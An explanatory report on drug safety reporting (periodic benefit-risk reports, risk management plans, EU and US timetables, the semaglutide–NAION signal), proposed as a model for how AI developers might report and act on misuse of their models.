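# Periodic Drug Safety Reports and Risk Management Plans as Templates for AI Misuse Reporting

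## Why drug companies keep reporting after approval, and what AI developers can see of misuse

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, understanding and preventing harm from medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the European Union, uses this World Health Organization (WHO) definition in its *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025). Most of the work happens after a drug is approved, when the company selling it must keep collecting reports of harm, analyse them at set times and adopt any safeguards that regulators require. Frontier developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a comparable problem. They test a model before release, but some people then misuse it by deliberately causing harm with it or breaking the developer's usage rules, sometimes in ways that no test anticipated.

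The company that holds the approval to sell a drug, known as the authorisation holder, submits the reports. In the EU, it answers to EMA and the member states' national authorities. EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), evaluates possible harms and recommends how to respond. Its members include regulators' experts and representatives of doctors and patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both approves drugs and supervises them afterwards.

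### What trials before approval miss

New medicines are tested on relatively few people before approval. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the EU approved it between 2011 and 2023 (*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*). The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Across both groups, the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017.

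Suppose a drug causes a reaction in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* people is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For 1,787 people, that is about 16%. Raising it to 95% would take roughly 30,000 people, and even then a single case would be weak evidence that the drug was the cause, since most illnesses also occur in people who never took it.

Trials are also short. Under international guidance, drugs that people will take for years should be tested in at least 1,000 participants in total, with 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues confirmed that 54% of ordinary long-term medicines met the six-month standard, though the true share may be higher because the approval documents for more than a third of them gave no six-month figure. Following 100 people for a year would still reveal very little about a harm that takes five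 years to develop.

In clinical trials, investigators also often exclude high-risk patients and people who take other drugs for other illnesses, and they watch the participants more closely than an ordinary clinic would. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013), the international standard for periodic reports, gives this as a reason to keep analysing a drug for as long as it is on sale.

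One example is semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug that the Danish company Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy. According to Novo Nordisk's *Risk Management Plan* (2026), the main trials excluded pregnant women, and the main weight-loss trials also excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide or had major depression in the previous two years. In July 2023, after receiving reports from ordinary use, the FDA began to investigate suicidal thoughts and behaviour among users of semaglutide and related drugs. Its initial review of trial data found no association, but those data are less reassuring about the groups Novo Nordisk had excluded.

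Semaglutide's trials were unusually large. In the studies that Novo Nordisk lists, 28,316 people took the drug for a total of 47,788 patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for one year). By September 2024, use after approval had reached an estimated 26.8 million patient-years, about 560 times as much. A rare eye condition called non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a sudden, painless loss of vision in one eye that can be permanent, became apparent only at that scale. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports that studies of adults with type 2 diabetes point to about one extra case per 10,000 person-years on semaglutide. At that rate, all of Novo Nordisk's trials together would be expected to produce about five extra cases, scattered over some thirty studies. Use after approval would have produced around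 2,700 if the rate held for every kind of user, which nobody has shown.

Pooling the trials is of limited help because there are so few cases. The FDA combined 126 trials of semaglutide and related drugs, with 134,253 patients in total, and found 15 probable cases of NAION, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). Ten were in patients on the drugs (6.4 per 100,000 person-years) and five were in patients on placebo (3.8 per 100,000 person-years). If two of the ten cases had been in the placebo group instead, the rates would have been about equal.

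### Urgent reports, periodic reports and standing plans

When a drug company learns that a patient has had a serious reaction that its drug may have caused, it must report the case to regulators quickly, without waiting to establish the cause. A reaction is serious if it results in death, danger to life, hospital admission, lasting disability or a birth defect. According to EUPATI's *Pharmacovigilance monitoring the safety of medicines*, a training text for patients, the term also covers any important medical event that might need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

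In a periodic report, by contrast, a company reviews everything it has learned about a drug over a fixed interval alongside what it already knew, and judges whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. The report's international name is the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER), and EU law calls it the periodic safety update report (PSUR). It is poorly suited to urgent warnings. ICH rules it out as the first notice of a significant new risk, and the Italian medicines agency, AIFA, reminds companies in *PSURs (Periodic safety update reports)* that filing one does not release them from the duty to report important new information.

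A plan of safeguards accompanies the reports. In the EU this is the risk management plan (RMP), where the company sets out the drug's important risks, how to reduce them and how it will study the remaining uncertainties. The FDA can require a related plan, the risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), for drugs with serious risks. A plan stays in force between reports, and the company revises it as the evidence changes.

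Merging these duties would be a mistake. A company that filed only periodic reports could wait months to report a death. If it only forwarded single cases, it would never have to analyze them together. Neither kind of report requires anyone to prescribe the drug more carefully.

### From a signal to a warning

Drug regulators use a few terms to describe how much they know about a harm. The definitions below follow the ICH glossary and EU usage, with semaglutide as the example.

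| Term | Meaning | Example from semaglutide |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Information suggesting a new risk, or a change in a known one, that has passed a first check and merits evaluation | The first evidence in 2024 of a link with NAION |
| Identified risk | A harm with adequate evidence that the drug causes it | Complications of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in people with type 2 diabetes |
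| Potential risk | A harm that there is reason to suspect but that nobody has confirmed | Medullary thyroid cancer, suspected because mice and rats developed thyroid tumours |
| Missing information | A gap in safety knowledge that could matter | Use in pregnancy |
| Exposure | How much people have used the drug: the denominator for any rate of harm | About 26.8 million patient-years after approval |
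| Risk minimisation measure | A step that prevents or reduces a harm | A warning about NAION on the label |

A risk management plan has to deal with "safety concerns", which are identified risks, potential risks or gaps in knowledge that are important enough to affect public health or the balance of benefit and risk.

NAION shows how a harm moves through these categories. The US first approved semaglutide in December 2017. The first reports of NAION in Danish patients came in the summer of 2024, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025). A study from a single American academic centre, published that July, found that diabetes patients on semaglutide developed the condition at about four times the rate of patients on other drugs. The estimate was uncertain, with an interval from 1.6 to 11 times, but it was enough for a signal.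 Two studies of Danish health registers followed, and the Danish agency pressed PRAC for a separate review. PRAC evaluated the link in a procedure that arose from its assessment of a periodic report. In June 2025 it concluded that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk and that NAION is a "very rare" side effect, meaning it may affect up to 1 in 10,000 users. EMA recommended adding it to the product information.

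The FDA took another seventeen months and was more cautious. In its *MedWatch Alert* (2026) of 9 November, it required a warning about a "potential increased risk" of NAION on every drug in semaglutide's class. Its own study of insurance-type health data had mixed results. Diabetes patients starting these drugs had a 43% higher rate of NAION than those starting one common alternative, and a 19% higher rate than those starting another, though the 19% difference could have been chance. WHO's *The use of semaglutide medicines* (2025) reports that a WHO advisory committee had also wanted NAION added to the risk management plan as a "potential" risk. Novo Nordisk's plan of January 2026 still does not list it, though the data in that plan stop in September 2024, before most of this evidence existed.

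So the labels on a risk are judgements, and competent people disagree about them. For the comparison with AI, it seems more important that both regulators told doctors and patients about the risk while the disagreement was open, without needing proof of a mechanism or a settled estimate of the risk's size.

### What an AI developer can see

Drug companies also have to consider misuse, but usually as a side issue. In its plan for semaglutide, Novo Nordisk considers whether anyone might take the drug recreationally or use it to facilitate an assault, and concludes after a paragraph of pharmacology that this is not a concern. Deliberate misuse of a general-purpose AI model needs a much longer discussion, and the developer starts with very different observations.

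An AI developer can often measure exposure better than a drug company can. Novo Nordisk cannot watch patients take semaglutide, so it estimates use by dividing the quantity it has shipped by an assumed daily dose, and it warns that the result may be too high or too low. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count users and conversations. It receives the prompts and generates the outputs, and it can connect them to an account and often to payment details or a network address. Automated classifiers can search this traffic for signs of misuse, such as malware development, and staff can examine what the classifiers flag. The developer also has a record of the requests it blocked and the accounts it suspended or banned.

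Developers still can't see all misuse. Under some business contracts, the developer does not keep the customer's prompts, and when a cloud company resells access to a model, the cloud company may hold the logs. A banned user can open another account or go to a competitor. Intent is also hard to judge, because a request to find the weak point in a login page looks much the same from an attacker as from a security tester hired by the site's owner.

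The larger gap in what developers can see is what happens after the model responds. Suppose a user asks for a polite message from a bank's fraud department, translated into Polish. The developer has the text but usually can't learn whether the user sent it, how many people received it or whether anyone lost money. Nor can it easily tell whether the user would have done just as well with a phrasebook. Drug trials use a comparison group to address this kind of question, but no one is going to randomly assign fraudsters to work with or without a model. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results, narrow the gap somewhat because their logs may contain part of an attack as it unfolds, but the logs still rarely show how much the victim was harmed.

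Victims can report little of the misuse that developers cannot see. A patient who wakes up blind in one eye generally knows which medicines they take, and so does the doctor who can report the case. Someone who has lost their savings to a scam does not know whether a model wrote the message, let alone which one, and the scammer, who does know, has good reason to keep quiet.

Developers can see even less of how people use downloaded models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and the developer doesn't receive their prompts. Users can retrain the model to stop it refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot ban them or recall their copies. The developer may have a download count, but like Novo Nordisk's shipping figures without any side-effect reports from doctors, it measures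 distribution and not harm.

A count of banned accounts is therefore hard to interpret, because it rises when misuse rises but also when a classifier improves or the developer hires more investigators. Still, developers of hosted models have a good deal to report, and some already publish cases in voluntary threat reports. A drug company, by contrast, must report on a fixed schedule, and a regulator can require it to act on the findings, as the FDA did over NAION. Could AI developers report misuse in the same way, and be required to adopt safeguards based on what they find?

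## The periodic benefit-risk report: its contents and how it tracks a signal

The format of a periodic report comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical standards. Its guideline E2C(R2), which EMA brought into effect in the EU in January 2013, divides the report into twenty numbered sections. A company must complete every section and state where it has no information. Assessors can then tell a company that looked and found nothing from one that skipped the question, or can at least hold the company to its answer.

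### From safety update to benefit-risk evaluation

ICH agreed on the first version of the guideline in 1996 and called the report it described a periodic safety update report. For each report, a company gathered the safety information it had received since the last one, compared it with the number of patients exposed, and considered whether to change the drug's safety information. ICH clarified the guideline in 2003.

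By 2012 companies were sending individual case reports to regulators electronically, and software could search the accumulated cases for patterns. Companies were also writing risk management plans that overlapped with the periodic report. The old format also had a more basic weakness, because nobody can judge a risk without knowing what patients gain by accepting it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of liver failure would rule out a headache tablet but might be tolerable in a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer.

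ICH therefore asked companies to evaluate benefits as well as risks, and to consider all the evidence to date while concentrating on what was new. In questions and answers published as EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2)* (2015), an ICH working group set up to explain the revision describes a shift from individual case reports to evaluating aggregate data. The document took its present name, PBRER, but EU law kept the older one. According to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013), EU law also prohibits companies from routinely including detailed lists of individual cases. The United States followed later, with FDA's *E2C(R2) Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report* (2016).

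### What goes into the twenty sections

| Function | Sections | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1–2 | The drug, its approved uses, the period covered and the countries that have approved it |
| Actions taken | 3–4 | Safety actions anywhere in the world, such as halting a trial or restricting a use, and changes to the drug's reference safety information |
| Exposure | 5 | How many people have taken the drug, in trials and in ordinary use, and how they used it |
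| Tabulated events | 6 | Counts of harmful events, without analysis |
| Study findings | 7–14 | Results from trials, observational studies, laboratory work and the literature, along with medication errors, failures of the drug to work and late news |
| Signals | 15 | A table of signals still under evaluation or closed during the period |
| Risks | 16 | Evaluations of closed signals, updated accounts of known risks and evidence on whether safeguards work |
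| Benefits | 17 | Evidence that the drug works in its approved uses |
| Benefit-risk judgement | 18 | Whether the benefits still outweigh the risks |
| Conclusions | 19 | Proposed changes to the product information, further studies or new safeguards |
| Appendices | 20 | Reference documents, full tables and lists of safety studies |

Sections 6 to 14 present data, and sections 15 and 16 interpret them. Suppose a company finds a new signal in a journal article. It summarises the article in section 11 and enters the signal in section 15. If a trial later refutes the signal, the company reports the trial's results in section 7, updates the entry in section 15 and explains its reasoning in section 16. Separating data from interpretation involves some repetition, as EMA acknowledges in its questions and answers, but it lets an assessor look up a result without extracting it from the company's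 argument.

The tables in section 6 deliberately contain no conclusions. For clinical trials, companies count every serious adverse event, including those the investigators thought were unrelated to the drug, and list them beside the events in patients who took a placebo or another drug. A comparison of heart attack rates between two groups is better evidence than one doctor's opinion about what caused a heart attack. Spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in unprompted, have no comparison group. ICH treats each one as a suspected reaction because people who report an event usually suspect the drug.

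In section 3, companies must describe safety actions taken in any country and explain the reasons, so a European assessor learns about a restriction in Japan and why it was imposed. EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (April 2026) warns that "interruption of the placing on the market" is not enough information by itself. Section 13 covers trials in which a drug for a serious disease failed to work, which is a safety matter because a patient who relies on an ineffective drug to prevent a heart attack may have one.

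### Telling what is new

Every report presents both interval and cumulative data. Interval data are those received since the previous report's cut-off date, called the data lock point. Cumulative data go back to the date of the drug's first approval anywhere in the world, which ICH calls the international birth date, or, for trial data, to the first authorised trial. Companies list the interval and cumulative counts of spontaneous reports side by side for each type of reaction.

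Either count would mislead on its own. Suppose a company receives two reports of liver failure every six months. Each pair could easily be a coincidence, and only the cumulative count, twelve after three years, shows that the cases keep coming. Or suppose a drug with 200 past reports of fainting receives 60 in six months, when it used to receive about 10. The total has risen by less than a third, but reports are arriving at six times the old rate. The company has to find out why. There might be a new formulation, or a newspaper story might have prompted more people to report.

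To decide what is new, a company also needs a written statement of what it already knew, called the reference safety information. This usually forms part of a core data sheet that the company maintains for the drug worldwide. It covers known reactions, warnings, interactions and when patients should not take the drug. The company attaches the version in force at the end of the reporting period and lists the significant changes since the last report. Because the core data sheet can differ from the label a regulator has approved, EMA also expects companies to consider what any change means for the EU label and to confirm in the report that they have done so.

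Counting cases requires a common vocabulary. One patient may report "passing out", another "fainting", while a doctor writes "syncope". Companies usually code such reports with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), in which each preferred term, such as syncope, belongs to a broader class, such as nervous system disorders. They must state which version they used, since a revision of the dictionary can change the counts even when the cases are the same. Coding can also hide a pattern by scattering similar cases across several terms. EMA asks companies to specify their search terms when they evaluate a signal, and gives juvenile idiopathic arthritis and Still's disease as an example of terms that a narrow search could miss.

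### Estimating how many people took the drug

A count of cases means little without an estimate of exposure, and ICH ranks the ways of making that estimate. It prefers the number of patients. If a company cannot estimate that, it may use patient-days of treatment or the number of prescriptions. It may use sales, measured by weight or in units such as tablets, only if those figures are also unavailable. The company can convert sales into patient-time using a defined daily dose, an assumed average dose for an adult, much as Novo Nordisk did for semaglutide.

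The conversion is simple:

patient-years = quantity sold ÷ (assumed daily dose × 365)

Suppose a company sells 730 kilograms of a drug and assumes that patients take 20 milligrams a day. That makes 100,000 patient-years of exposure. If the company has 40 reports of a reaction, the reporting rate is 4 per 10,000 patient-years. If patients actually take 10 milligrams a day, the exposure doubles and the same 40 reports give half the rate. If some tablets are never sold by pharmacies or never swallowed by patients, the exposure is lower and the rate is higher. Because many reactions go unreported, the reporting rate may also be well below the rate of reactions.

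Patient-years also don't show how long each person took the drug. The same 100,000 patient-years could represent 100,000 people treated for a year or 1.2 million treated for a month. If a reaction always occurs in the first week, 12 times as many people were at risk of it in the second case. EMA asks companies to give the number of patients together with the length of treatment where they can, and to explain any discrepancy with the figures in their previous report. Under the ICH guideline, companies also break exposure down by age, sex, dose, region and approved use where the data allow. A company that changes its method must show the results of both the old and the new one, so that readers don't mistake the effect of the new method for a change in use.

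Companies have to consider how people use the drug as well as how much of it they use. EU law requires an analysis of how actual use differs from approved use, and ICH has a heading within section 5 for "other post-approval use", where companies describe patterns of overdose, abuse, misuse or use outside the approved instructions, such as prescribing an epilepsy drug for migraine, if these help to interpret the safety data. In EU drug regulation, misuse means intentional and inappropriate use outside the terms of a drug's approval. The person at risk is usually the one taking the drug, whereas AI misuse more often harms someone other than the user.

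Under EMA's Module VII, companies should summarise relevant patterns of use, including misuse, even when no adverse reaction accompanies them. They may learn of these patterns from complaints, medical enquiries or digital media, and their literature searches should include abuse and misuse that caused no symptoms. EMA lists "misuse not highlighted" among its examples of a poor-quality report.

### How a signal enters the report

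A company should already know about any signal it will discuss before it begins writing the periodic report. ICH does not intend the report for detecting new safety concerns or giving first notice of them. Companies look for signals continuously by screening incoming cases, reading journals and monitoring EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions.

EMA concedes in Module VII that reviewing the data for a report may reveal new safety issues. But a company that relied on this review to discover harms would find them far too late.

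A statistical oddity becomes a signal only after it passes a first check. One common screening method compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs. If stroke appears in 2% of reports about the drug and 0.5% of reports about all others, the ratio is four. The drug might be causing strokes, or its users might be older than average.

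A company may open a signal because of a statistical finding, a single well-documented case, a trial result or a question from a regulator. It may also open one about a risk it has already identified, if new evidence suggests that the harm is worse or more common than it thought. For example, temporary rises in liver enzymes may be an identified risk of a drug, but a report of liver failure would be a new signal.

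The signal table in section 15 has eight fields. ICH illustrates them with one signal about stroke and another about Stevens-Johnson syndrome (SJS), a rare and sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels.

| Field | Ongoing signal | Closed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal term | Stroke | SJS |
| Date detected | Month and year | Month and year |
| Status | Ongoing | Closed |
| Date closed | Not yet applicable | Month and year |
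| Source | A meta-analysis, which pools the results of published trials | Spontaneous reports and one case in a trial after approval |
| Reason for evaluation and key data | A statistically significant increase in frequency | Rash already an identified risk; no SJS in trials before approval; four reports within six months of approval, with plausible timing and no apparent alternative cause |
| Method of evaluation | Review of the meta-analysis and other available data | Follow-up of the reports, with a visit to one hospital; review of all cases by a company dermatologist; literature searches |
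| Action taken or planned | Pending | New warning; letter to oncologists; survey six months after the letter; updated risk management plan |

### Evaluating the signal

The company in the SJS example already recognised rash as a risk of its drug, but SJS is so much more dangerous than rash that the new reports needed a separate evaluation.

Suppose that SJS normally affects five people in a million each year, and that 20,000 patients took the drug for the first six months. If the drug had no effect on the risk, the expected number of cases would be 20,000 × 0.5 × 5/1,000,000, or 0.05. The four cases are eighty times that. But cancer patients often take several medicines, and some other medicines can cause SJS. The company could check the diagnoses, the dates and what else the patients had taken by following up the reports and visiting the hospital.

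The company sets out its evaluation in section 16: where the signal came from, how it searched for evidence, what it found and what it concludes. EMA asks it to review all the cumulative evidence for and against a causal link. For spontaneous reports, it matters how soon the reaction began, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it returned if they took it again, though deliberately restarting the drug after SJS would be reckless. Companies can also use the Bradford Hill criteria, a set of considerations for judging causation, such as the strength and consistency of an association. They may not reject a case solely because the person who reported it thought the drug was not the cause. EMA also describes past evaluations in which companies mentioned deaths without explaining them, which led assessors to ask a series of questions.

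A company needs evidence against a causal link to refute a signal. If the evidence supports a link, the company classifies the harm as an identified risk, or as a potential risk if the link is unconfirmed. ICH does not specify how the company classified SJS, but the company added a warning, which it is unlikely to have done if it had refuted the signal.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the signal stays open, and the company returns to it in the next report or, if the matter is serious or urgent, in a separate procedure. Once PRAC agrees that a company has refuted a signal, routine monitoring is normally enough, and EMA discourages extra follow-up done only as a precaution. The company reopens the question if significant new evidence appears.

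In *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026), EMA advises its assessors that the more people have taken a drug, the more evidence is generally needed to change its product information. Among ten million users, some will develop almost any illness by coincidence, so a handful of cases is weaker evidence against the drug than it would be among ten thousand. EMA makes an exception for a well-documented case with a definite causal link, which may be enough on its own at any stage.

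Assessors work mainly from the company's own data. EMA does not expect them to search the literature or EudraVigilance routinely, though they can ask the company to address evidence it has left out. The company therefore has considerable influence over what the assessor sees, so the rules about search terms, rejected cases and unexplained deaths matter more than they might seem to.

Companies include details of individual patients only when the argument depends on them. In the SJS example, the company might describe the clearest case, but it would write a clinical evaluation rather than copy the original report. EMA tells companies to limit patient-level data to what the analysis requires and to leave out initials, dates of birth and patient identification numbers unless these are strictly necessary.

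### Describing the risk and checking the safeguards

If a risk is important, the company describes it more fully in a later part of section 16. Importance depends on how serious, frequent, preventable and reversible the harm is, and on its effect on public health. A common reaction may not count as important if it is mild and passes quickly. For SJS, the company would estimate how often it occurs and state how uncertain that estimate is. It would also consider who is most at risk, whether the dose affects the risk, whether doctors can catch the reaction early and how well patients recover.

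ICH includes both relative and absolute risk in this description. Either figure alone could mislead readers about NAION, because a doubling of the risk sounds alarming and one extra case per 10,000 person-years could sound trivial, even for a drug that millions of people take.

Regulators in different countries may classify the same risk differently. ICH's working group suggests that companies list such a risk as both identified and potential, with footnotes showing which regulators hold which view, as EMA's questions and answers illustrate. A company can then report the disagreement without resolving it first.

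The final part of section 16 covers whether the safeguards work. In the SJS example, the company sent a letter to oncologists and planned a survey six months later. The survey might show that oncologists had read the letter and understood the warning. To show that fewer patients were developing SJS, the company would need to compare cases per patient treated before and after the letter. With so few cases, the comparison might be inconclusive.

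The EU already required companies to report the results of any assessment of their safeguards. Under a July 2025 regulation, they must also report how far they have put those safeguards into practice. EMA expects them to use this evidence to propose new safeguards, changes to existing ones or an end to those that patients no longer need.

### Weighing benefits against risks

Section 17 presents evidence that the drug works, from both trials and ordinary medical practice. In section 18, the company weighs that evidence against the risks, separately for each approved use and, where the balance differs, for different groups of patients. It concentrates on the benefits and risks that could affect the overall judgement, which may be fewer than those it has classed as important. It also considers how serious the disease is and the alternatives to the drug, including no treatment.

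Suppose a cancer drug prevents 200 deaths a year among 10,000 patients and causes four cases of SJS, one of them fatal. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of that, the drug would still save far more people than SJS killed. A hay fever tablet with the same rate of SJS would almost certainly be unacceptable, because hay fever is not fatal and other tablets relieve it. The case for the cancer drug would weaken if a competitor introduced a drug that prevented as many deaths without causing SJS, even though the older drug's own benefits and risks had stayed the same.

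Real comparisons are seldom this easy, because benefits and harms are measured in different units. For example, a company may have to compare weight loss with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing the sight in one eye. ICH prescribes no formula for this. A company may use a quantitative method if it explains the method. Whether or not it uses one, it must make its assumptions and weightings clear and describe how uncertainty affects the result. It must not consider cost-effectiveness.

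The comparison is deliberately lopsided, in that companies count the risks of every use of the drug, including misuse, but generally count benefits only in approved uses. Suppose doctors prescribe an epilepsy drug for migraine, a use no regulator has approved. Any harm to the migraine patients counts against the drug, but their relief normally doesn't count in its favour. A company therefore can't excuse the harms of unapproved use by pointing to benefits that no regulator has assessed.

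Most reports do not need a full analysis of this kind. EMA assumes that the benefits outweighed the risks at the start of the reporting period, because regulators had already concluded this, and focuses on what has changed. If little has changed, the company can be brief. This saves much work, but a drug's benefit-risk balance could worsen through a series of changes that each seem minor. Assessors may notice such a decline by reviewing the cumulative data.

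In section 19 the company proposes what to do next, such as adding a warning, studying an unresolved risk or strengthening a safeguard. It also considers whether to include these proposals in the risk management plan. Regulators then decide whether the proposals are sufficient.

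## Reporting timetables and how an assessment becomes a binding change

In the EU, regulators have a fixed number of days to assess a periodic report and decide whether to change the drug's approval. EU rules also set companies' reporting dates. A company may have to report every six months on a new drug and only every few years on an old one.

### How often companies report in the EU

By default, companies report every six months from approval, even before they start selling the drug. They keep doing so for the first two years of EU sales, then report once a year for two years and every three years after that.

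Companies follow the list of EU reference dates, which covers every substance that regulators assess at EU level. For each substance, the list gives the reporting frequency, data lock point and submission deadline. According to EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, the list is legally binding and overrides both the default cycle and any reporting frequency written into a drug's approval.

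Regulators need a common list because several companies may sell the same substance under approvals granted years apart. If each company counted from its own approval date, the reports would cover different periods and arrive at different times. The list instead gives all the companies the same data lock point, counted from the substance's first approval in the EU.

EMA updates the list every month, and changes normally take effect six months after publication. Companies are responsible for checking it. They can ask for a change for public health reasons, to avoid duplicate assessments, or to match timetables elsewhere.

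PRAC reconsiders how often reports are due each time it assesses a substance. EMA's *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026) advises assessors to base the frequency on risk. Reports on new substances are generally due every six months at first. For a vaccine in a pandemic, companies may also have to send summary safety reports every month or two. A drug with few users may need a longer interval, because six months of data would reveal very little. An unfinished safety study does not justify keeping the interval short, since the company can report the results separately.

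Companies have 70 days after the data lock point to submit a report that covers up to a year, and 90 days if it covers a longer period. Regulators can demand an extra report at any time, which is due within 90 days of the data lock point unless they set another deadline.

Companies that sell generics, which are copies of existing drugs, are usually exempt from periodic reporting. The company that introduced the original drug must report on the substance as a whole, including EudraVigilance cases in which the patient took a generic. The exemption covers much of the market. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), 90% of new medicines entering the EU market do so through national approvals, and most of these are generics.

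Generic companies may have to start reporting if the original drug loses its approval, since no one else would then report on the substance. Regulators can also require reports through the reference date list, as a condition of approval or in response to a safety concern. But EMA advises assessors not to end generics' exemption from reporting just because a risk is incompletely understood.

### The US timetable

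American companies report more often. The US rule is 21 CFR 314.80, reproduced in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Default cycle | Every six months until two years after launch, yearly for two years, then every three years | Quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly |
| Deadline | 70 days after the data lock point, or 90 if the report covers more than a year | 30 days after the quarter ends, or 60 days after the anniversary of approval |
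| How regulators change the cycle | Through the list of reference dates | By written notice from the FDA |
| Generics | Usually exempt | Must report |
| Reports in the first ten years, if sales begin at approval | 8 | 19 |

The US report is much narrower than a PBRER. It contains a summary and analysis, a history of safety actions and the individual case reports that the company has not already sent. Companies have 15 days to report reactions that are both serious and missing from the label, so the periodic report mostly adds milder or already known reactions. Apart from its analysis of the 15-day reports, it does not have to cover foreign experience, studies after approval or the scientific literature. It also does not have to evaluate the drug's benefits.

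A company that already writes a PBRER for other countries can ask the FDA to accept it in place of the ordinary US report. The FDA generally agrees, but it routinely refuses requests to report less than once a year, according to its *Responding to Requests for Waivers of Postmarketing Safety Reporting Requirements* (2022). For example, a company that prepares a PBRER every three years must file the ordinary US report in the two years between, according to the FDA's *Providing Postmarketing Periodic Safety Reports in the ICH E2C(R2) Format* (2016). During a drug's first three years on the market, a company may also ask to replace quarterly reports with a PBRER every six or twelve months, and the FDA decides case by case.

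If a company fails to keep the required records and make its reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval. Unlike the EU procedure, however, 21 CFR 314.80 sets no deadline for the FDA to assess a report and does not list the possible outcomes.

### The EU single assessment

A drug can reach the EU market through a central approval from the European Commission, which covers the whole EU, or through approvals from national authorities. The same substance may therefore be in many products with different owners and labels. If at least two member states have approved the substance, regulators review all the reports on it in one procedure, called the single assessment.

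A member of PRAC, called the rapporteur, leads the review if any of the products has a central approval. If all the approvals are national, one member state leads it. The same timetable applies even when the review covers a single centrally approved product.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessment begins |
| 60 | The lead assessor issues a preliminary report, with any questions for the companies |
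| 90 | Companies answer, and PRAC members and member states comment |
| 105 | The lead assessor updates the report if necessary |
| 120 | PRAC adopts its recommendation |
| 134 | If PRAC has recommended changing, suspending or revoking an approval, a second committee gives its view |
| Up to 67 days later | The European Commission issues a decision, if the case requires one |

Companies have 30 days to answer questions and cannot extend the deadline. The lead assessor then has 15 days to review the answers. To make these deadlines workable, EMA tells assessors to ask only questions that could lead to regulatory action or affect the benefit-risk balance. Other important questions can wait for the next report, and questions that are only nice to have should be left out.

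A company that strongly disagrees with the updated report has two working days to object in writing and ask to address PRAC in person. If the company does not reply, EMA assumes it does not want a hearing. PRAC discusses the most serious proposals, such as suspending an approval or lowering the recommended dose, the month before it adopts its recommendation.

PRAC can recommend one of four outcomes:

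- **Maintain:** the approval continues on its existing terms.
- **Vary:** the terms change, for example to add a side effect to the label or stop a group of patients from taking the drug.
- **Suspend:** the company must stop selling the drug until regulators lift the suspension.
- **Revoke:** the approval ends.

If PRAC recommends maintaining the approval, the procedure ends there. This does not mean PRAC has endorsed every approved use, since it has mainly considered what changed during the reporting period. PRAC can also ask for more data or a different reporting frequency. It can restrict or remove an approved use on safety grounds, but it cannot add one, even with strong new evidence of benefit.

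PRAC's other recommendations go to a second committee. If the review includes a central product, this is the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), EMA's main scientific committee for human medicines. The Commission then makes a legally binding decision, which directly changes the labels of central products. For national products, the decision is addressed to the member states, which have 30 days to implement it.

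If all the products have national approvals, the recommendation goes to the CMDh, a coordination group representing the member states. A unanimous position is binding without a Commission decision, and companies have 105 days to apply for the label change, including 45 days for translation. If the group is divided, it adopts a majority position and the Commission decides.

### Why every company gets the same wording

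Suppose six companies sell the same blood pressure tablet, and their combined data show that it can damage the kidneys. Only two of the six labels already mention the risk. If each company could choose its own warning, the warning a patient received would depend on which brand the pharmacist had in stock. EMA therefore expects PRAC to adopt one text for all the products in the assessment, including those whose labels already cover the risk.

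The text applies even to a company that has received no reports of kidney damage, because it may have too few patients to have seen a case and its tablets contain the same substance as other companies' tablets. For the same reason, generic companies outside the assessment must apply to update their labels, usually within about two months of the Commission's decision or of hearing from EMA.

PRAC can allow different wording where the products differ in a relevant way. For example, a warning about injection-site infections would not apply to a tablet. A company whose nationally approved product has a fuller warning can also ask its national authority whether to keep the extra text. PRAC standardises only the points that the new data support, and EMA does not let assessors use the procedure to remove other differences between the labels.

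The companies also see one another's evidence, because the lead assessor puts it into a single assessment report that EMA shares with all of them unredacted. EMA does not treat data in a standard periodic report as commercially confidential, but companies may not use what they receive for any other purpose.

### From the first NAION reports to a new warning

PRAC's review of semaglutide and NAION took longer than one assessment. Citeline's *Ozempic & NAION* reported that PRAC took up the possible link while assessing semaglutide's latest periodic report, after the first signs of it appeared in the summer of 2024.

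PRAC reached its conclusion in a follow-up measure that, according to EMA, arose from the periodic assessment. In such a measure, the company submits more data outside the normal reporting cycle, typically two to six months after PRAC's recommendation on the periodic report.

By 31 May 2025 the Danish Medicines Agency had received 28 reports of NAION in patients taking semaglutide, 15 involving Wegovy and 13 involving Ozempic. PRAC considered reports from ordinary use alongside laboratory research, clinical trials and the large studies comparing users with non-users.

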